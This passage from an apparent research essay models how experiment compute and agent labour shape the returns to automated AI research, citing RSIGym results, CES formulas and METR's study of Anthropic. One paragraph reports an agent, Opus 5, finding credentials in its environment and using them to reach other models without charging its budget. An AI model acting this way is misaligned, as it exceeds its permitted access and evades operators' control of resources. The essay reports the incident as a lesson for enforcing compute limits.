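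A larger budget did not help much either. Meng and colleagues gave Opus 5 and Astra $1,000 each for software repair and command-line tasks. Three of the four results improved, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. On the command-line tasks, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much as before and scored 6 points lower. Neither agent spent the whole amount, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

The agents' preference for changes that need little compute was probably partly justified. In eight of ten comparisons with the same scaffolding and tasks, the version with more training did worse. When Opus 5 could change only the scaffolding of an already post-trained model, it raised the software-repair score by 17 points and the command-line score by 12. When it could change only the training data of the original model, neither score moved by more than 2 points. But DeepSeek used training to raise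 its software-repair score in development from 34% to 60% with the same scaffolding.

The ranking of the agents is uncertain because each ran only once per benchmark and could see the test tasks during development. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. With only three runs of each, the weaker combination would have come out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. *RSIGym* also can't show how agents treat very large tests, since $500 buys about 200 GPU-hours and idea B needs 10,000.

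### Reserving compute for large tests

A company can set aside part of its compute for large tests, so that agents can't use it all on small ones. Suppose it has 20,000 GPU-hours and free labour, and reserves half of those hours for one test like B. If it has at least 2,000 ideas like A, the reserve lowers the expected gain from 20% to 13%. If it has only 500, the small tests use 5,000 GPU-hours and the rest would otherwise sit idle, so the reserve raises the expected gain from 5% to 8%. The reserve raises the expected gain whenever there are fewer than 1,300 ideas like A.

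The reserve will often look like a waste, because nine out of ten tests like B fail and there is a 35% chance that ten of them will all fail. Managers who judge the reserve by its recent results may cancel it too early. It can also be wasted on bad ideas if the agents are poor at choosing large tests, so the company should require a pilot or a written prediction before each one.

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a similar rule for individual agents, under which an agent must try a completely new mechanism every few experiments, however low it rates the mechanism's chances. They also suggest developing several designs in parallel and rechecking the most important findings whenever the scale changes. They have not tested these proposals, each of which takes experiments away from improving the current best design.

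Du and Chung tested a way to make agents persist. Each agent had to commit to a research direction for a minimum period and, every 50 turns, reconsider whether its work would matter to human researchers. On one task, the agents rediscovered 76% of the paper's findings with both rules and 58% without them. Du and Chung ran each version only three times and did not test the rules separately. The commitment rule also makes an agent that picks a bad direction stay with it longer.

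Fresh starts can help an agent that has settled into a narrow set of ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) interrupted long searches after a third and two-thirds of the budget. Each time, four copies of the agent continued from the same files but without the earlier conversation, and the search went on from the best copy. Across 13 tasks, this method's average normalised score was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted search and 0.54 for the best of four separate searches with the same total budget. The two interruptions used about 48% of the budget, and three-quarters of that went to discarded copies. Because the method keeps only the copy with the highest early score, it could also eliminate an idea that needs a long test to show its value.

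The right amount of exploration probably changes during a project. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports better results when a system adjusts its exploration to the remaining budget than when it explores at a constant rate. But choosing plans at random did best on two of the tasks, so no single rule suits every problem.

Telling agents to explore may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit to an approach too early in pilot runs, so they told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but the agents still settled too soon. Karim and Keon had more success giving their models a list of untried candidates. The models that had been retesting too much did less of it, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

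The company also has to enforce any compute reserve outside the agent's control. In one *RSIGym* run, Opus 5 found login credentials in its environment and used them to reach other models without charging the experiment's budget. The requests cost about six cents before Meng and colleagues stopped the run, but an agent with similar access to a company's job scheduler could use the compute reserved for large tests.

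## How experiment cost shapes the returns to automated research

Companies that automate research get far more labour from the same chips, but their experiments still take compute and time. How much automation speeds up AI progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how well extra labour can make up for limited experiments. Both probably differ between areas such as kernels and architectures, so a single average for all research can be misleading.

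### Why returns above 1 mean acceleration

The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and experiments use no compute. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. So

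next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort, so it takes 19% longer even with twice as many researchers. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
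|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days |

Forecasters call a sustained acceleration on a fixed supply of chips a "software intelligence explosion." It can't continue forever, because the doublings would become infinitely fast, but the model doesn't predict when it would stop.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and AI companies' staff about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Other central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so the data don't establish whether r is above 1.

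Progress can also stall because people still have to do too many of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both an r above 1 and AI taking over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that sampled the uncertain inputs. Slow efficiency growth was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

Tadepalli includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recommend counting both, along with staff, and weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. This can move Tadepalli's r from above 1 to below it. If staff and experiment compute each account for half of spending, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year (an estimate they cite for AI chips overall), research effort grows faster than staff alone and r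 falls from 1.07 to 0.90.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated the current strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though this figure has been rising.

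### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe production with a formula that has constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research with equal weights, it is

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute here means experiment compute. Both inputs and the speed of progress equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of progress.

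Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses ρ = −0.2 as an example. As labour grows without limit, labour^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. The speed of progress then approaches (½)^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

| Labour, compared with today | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
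|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The first column of speeds uses a value of ρ close to an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI has used that estimate to argue that a software-only acceleration would be short-lived. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of about 2 and 100 respectively.

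When ρ is 0, the formula becomes

speed = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, which is ½ in the table, measures how much progress depends on labour. If compute is fixed, doubling labour raises research effort only 1.41-fold. There is no ceiling in this case, but progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. With an exponent of ½, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates above.

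### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' spending responded to prices. A company that shifts its spending heavily towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages can probably replace one with the other.

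They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is above 1, extra labour can keep making up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, extra labour can do so only up to a limit.

The first model used total research compute. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which means that a fixed amount of compute would put no ceiling on research output as labor grows.

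The second model used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. These experiments had become more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

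The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate depends only on how headcount changed with prices, after accounting for training compute, and not on independent data about how many experiments companies chose to run. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

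### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute probably won't limit a software explosion until its late stages. Among his reasons is that most estimates of ρ describe what happens within about a year, while longer-term estimates tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because companies learn to organise production around the input they have more of. AI researchers that think quickly might make this adjustment in days or weeks. He also notes that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, not a thousandfold.

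Those settings increased the number of workers but not their quality. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was a factor of six. Eight guesses aren't strong evidence, but they suggest that headcount alone understates what better AI researchers could add.

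Another argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and that more efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. If so, both inputs in the formula with ρ = 0 grow with software efficiency, and the condition for acceleration changes from r × a > 1 back to r > 1.

Efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments only if those experiments can stay at the same level of capability. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, each experiment grows as the frontier advances, and the gains don't increase the number they can run. Davidson replies that progress hasn't slowed even though near-frontier experiments have become rarer over the past decade. That is good evidence against such experiments being strictly necessary. But total compute and the number of researchers grew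 rapidly over the same period, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent labour could surely speed up progress more than tenfold by saving compute in the ways described earlier. Nobody has tried these methods at that scale, so someone who expects a sixfold ceiling could reasonably disagree.

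Davidson's highest-ranked argument is that developers have several routes to better AI and need only one that avoids compute-intensive experiments. The argument's strength depends on how much progress is possible in areas where tests need little compute.

Davidson says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference early on. The table partly supports this. With ten times as much labour, the speed is 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, but with a thousand times as much, the speeds are already 10 and 32. Davidson's overall estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10 to 40% chance that software alone brings a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

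Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a problem with the historical data behind r. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few improvements that become more valuable as companies train larger models. If so, measured efficiency rises partly because training compute has grown, even if researchers find nothing new, and this part of the progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips.

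The effect on r could be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Dividing by the same growth in staff gives an r of about 1.07 at frontier scale and 0.47 at small scale. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which would still have its large training runs and could look for ideas that work at that scale. But using the higher figure in a forecast means assuming that researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep finding improvements as valuable as those that growing compute has brought.

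### When some areas speed up more than others

All these models treat AI research as one activity, though the cost of testing an idea ranges from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands. Suppose two areas contribute equally to progress. In the first, which includes work like exact speedups, tests need little compute and labour's exponent is 0.8. In the second, which includes work like new architectures, tests need a lot of compute and labour's exponent is 0.2. These exponents are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

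If labour rises tenfold in both areas and experiment compute stays the same, then

- the area with cheap tests speeds up by 10^0.8, or 6.3 times
- the area with expensive tests speeds up by 10^0.2, or 1.6 times
- the average is about 4 times

Using the average exponent of 0.5 for every area would give a speedup of only 3.2 times. A forecaster who ignores the difference between the areas therefore underestimates the initial speedup and may overestimate how long it lasts.

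Researchers working at 6.3 times the usual speed use up more than six years' worth of ideas that are cheap to test in one year. The next table shows how the overall speed changes as the remaining cheap ideas become less productive, while the other area continues at 1.6 times its old speed.

| Progress per unit of effort in the cheap area, compared with the start | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 |
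| 50% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 0% | 0.8 |

In the last row, progress is slower than before automation, despite ten times as much labour, because the company has lost an area that used to provide half of its progress. In practice the company would move that area's labour and compute to the expensive area. If the two areas had equal amounts of both, this would double the expensive area's speed and bring the overall figure back to 1.6.

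The slow area can also limit progress when researchers never run out of ideas that are cheap to test. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which producing an answer requires two processes, each using half of the total compute. Human researchers were halving the compute needed for each process every year. With ten times as much labour, the compute needed falls 6.3 times as fast for one process and 1.6 times as fast for the other.

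| Time since labour rose tenfold | Fast-improving process as a share of cost | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 16% | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 4% | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 0.1% | 1.6 |

After a year, the fast-improving process uses so little compute that reducing it further hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because an area reaches a natural limit. For example, if a kernel already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can easily verify a result, as in optimising inference, and less with architectures.

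But progress in the fast area can make research in the slow area cheaper. If better training code halves the cost of every architecture test, the company can run twice as many. With a compute exponent of 0.8, this speeds up the slow area 1.74-fold, slightly more than the tenfold increase in labour did. Rapid progress in training efficiency could therefore last longer than rapid progress in, for example, scaffolding, which doesn't make pretraining experiments cheaper. Many gains also multiply instead of adding up as costs do. A company that halves the cost of training and separately halves the cost of inference benefits fully from both.

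### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The best real case to compare with these models is Anthropic, where agents already do much of the engineering. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

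The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. It also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. This matters for the two-area model because agents could be progressing rapidly on what benchmarks measure and much more slowly on other abilities.

Anthropic redacted the evidence that led METR to attribute so much of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

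The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each saw their models' rate of improvement about double once. OpenAI's doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's might also have come from large-scale RL, only later. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and its doubts about late 2025 are consistent with both explanations. The public data alone can't rule out that RL caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

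### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress in capabilities comes from both growth in training compute and better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. If software used to account for half of the progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it used to account for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and its causes.

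Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software research, with no ceiling on the speedup, so the labour required grows with the square of the speedup. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, researchers need more help to maintain it, and Cotra estimates that this takes a labour speedup of roughly tenfold. Anthropic employees' informal reports average about twelvefold. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain.

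A tenfold speedup in this sense means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would help less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition and describes even a fourfold speedup as very unlikely for the models it discusses.

The second step is sensitive to experiment cost. The table shows the labour speedup needed to make software research 2.5 or 3 times as fast with fixed experiment compute, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

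| Assumption | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's exponent is 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Labour's exponent is 0.5, as Cotra assumes | 6.3 | 9 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 11 | 22 |
| Labour's exponent is 0.2 | 98 | 243 |

A fourfold speedup of the researchers would be enough if most of the acceleration came from areas where tests take little compute, but the required speedup would be implausibly high if it came from architecture research at fixed compute. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore depends on which kinds of research improved, and the published version of METR's assessment doesn't include that information.

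A July note from METR (2026) contains a lower guess, that research and development as a whole would become twice as fast if researchers became about 3.5 times as fast. This implies an exponent of 0.55 for labour, close to Cotra's assumption. Much of the difference arises because the note concerns a doubling of research progress without counting increases in compute, while Cotra first calculates how fast software has to improve to double capabilities progress as a whole. With the note's exponent, making software improve three times as fast would take a labour speedup of 7.4.

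### How much of the acceleration came from experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But a company can also speed up software research by running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong reason to do so, because if AI lets researchers produce several times as many ideas, the company needs more compute to test them.

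Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes labour three times as productive and the company also triples its experiment compute, software research becomes three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. If METR's 80% figure covers both labour and compute, AI labour accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the total acceleration.

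This account requires much less help from AI than Cotra's does. Making researchers three times faster and tripling their experiment compute has the same effect as making them 7.4 times faster with no extra compute.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute as much as its AI labour, beyond the growth it would have had anyway. The company may not have been able to get that many chips, or may have needed them to serve users. If a threefold speedup of labour led to only a 1.7-fold extra increase in compute, AI's share would be 57%. The extra increase would have to be at least 2.2-fold to bring AI's share below half. Compute could explain much of the acceleration, but Anthropic has not published how its experiment compute changed, so it is unclear whether it did.

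Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. Without agents, Anthropic would have had fewer ideas to test and less reason to buy the extra compute, so METR could reasonably credit the whole effect to AI. Tadepalli's division of the gain is more useful for deciding whether to regulate compute. If 45% of the gain came from extra experiments, limiting experiment compute would slow the acceleration even if agents kept improving. Tadepalli argues that the result favours such limits.

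### What the different views predict

METR's result counts against the lowest ceilings in the earlier table, but a doubling of progress is compatible with most of them, so the result doesn't settle the debate about bottlenecks. With equal weights, labour alone could not speed up software research 2.5-fold if ρ were below about −0.76. A speedup that large would therefore mean that economists' lowest estimate, −1.2, is wrong for AI research, unless extra experiment compute contributed to the speedup.

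The views differ more about what comes next, especially about what would happen if Anthropic's experiment compute returned to its earlier growth rate while its agents kept improving.

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Labour does most of the work (Cotra) | Progress continues to accelerate, possibly very quickly |
| Labour and extra compute share the work (Tadepalli) | Software research falls from 3 times its old speed to about 1.8 times, then rises again as agents improve |
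| Near-frontier experiments are essential (Whitfill and Wu's second model) | Better agents bring almost no further speedup |
| Areas differ greatly | Kernels, inference and other areas with cheap tests improve quickly, then overall progress slows |
| The acceleration came from RL (nostalgebraist) | Progress stays at its new speed, whatever happens to agents |

Several of these views could be true at different times. For example, labour could drive most progress while there are still ideas that take little compute to test, and experiments could become the main limit afterwards. Even if Anthropic's models got better every month, observers couldn't distinguish the views without also knowing how much experiment compute the company used and which areas improved. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide experiment compute between areas over time, and how much inference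 compute they use for research, for which there is no public data.

### Experiments that limit researchers' compute

Companies could measure the effect of compute more directly by giving randomly chosen researchers less of it. A company might have one group work on a set of problems with its usual number of GPU-hours and another with a tenth as many, then compare how far each group gets. The next table shows what share of the first group's progress the second would make under different assumptions, all of which give labour and compute equal weight.

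| Assumption | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| ρ = 0 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| ρ = −0.2 | 70% | 28% | 6% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Halving the compute would reveal little unless the elasticity is close to zero, because the first three predictions are almost the same. If the progress of individual researchers typically varies by a factor of about 1.6, the earlier formula for seeds implies that distinguishing 73% from 70% would take about 1,700 researchers per group. After a tenfold cut, distinguishing 46% from 28% would take about 15 per group.

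METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that companies could adapt. METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned each of them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot did not vary compute. Companies could add a second random assignment, to a large or small GPU budget, to test whether a better model helps less when experiments are scarce. Testing a faster script takes little compute, so they would also have to include tasks that need more, such as choosing an architecture. With the exponents from the two-area example, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 63% of the progress in the area with low-compute experiments and only 16% in the area with high-compute ones.

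Agents make such experiments much easier to run. Thirty attempts at a *TasteVal* task by Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $8,500, and researchers could vary how many agents share a GPU or how long each agent thinks between experiments. This would test whether extra labour can replace missing compute, as the formulas assume when ρ is close to 0.

A short experiment could overstate or understate how much compute limits research. Researchers who suddenly lose most of their compute may not have time to learn how to manage without it, so the result would overstate the bottleneck. But small tasks leave out the expensive confirmation runs that a frontier model needs, which would understate it. A company could address both problems by varying the compute of whole teams for several months. It would probably be reluctant to take chips away from important work, but it could instead choose at random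 which teams receive new capacity first.
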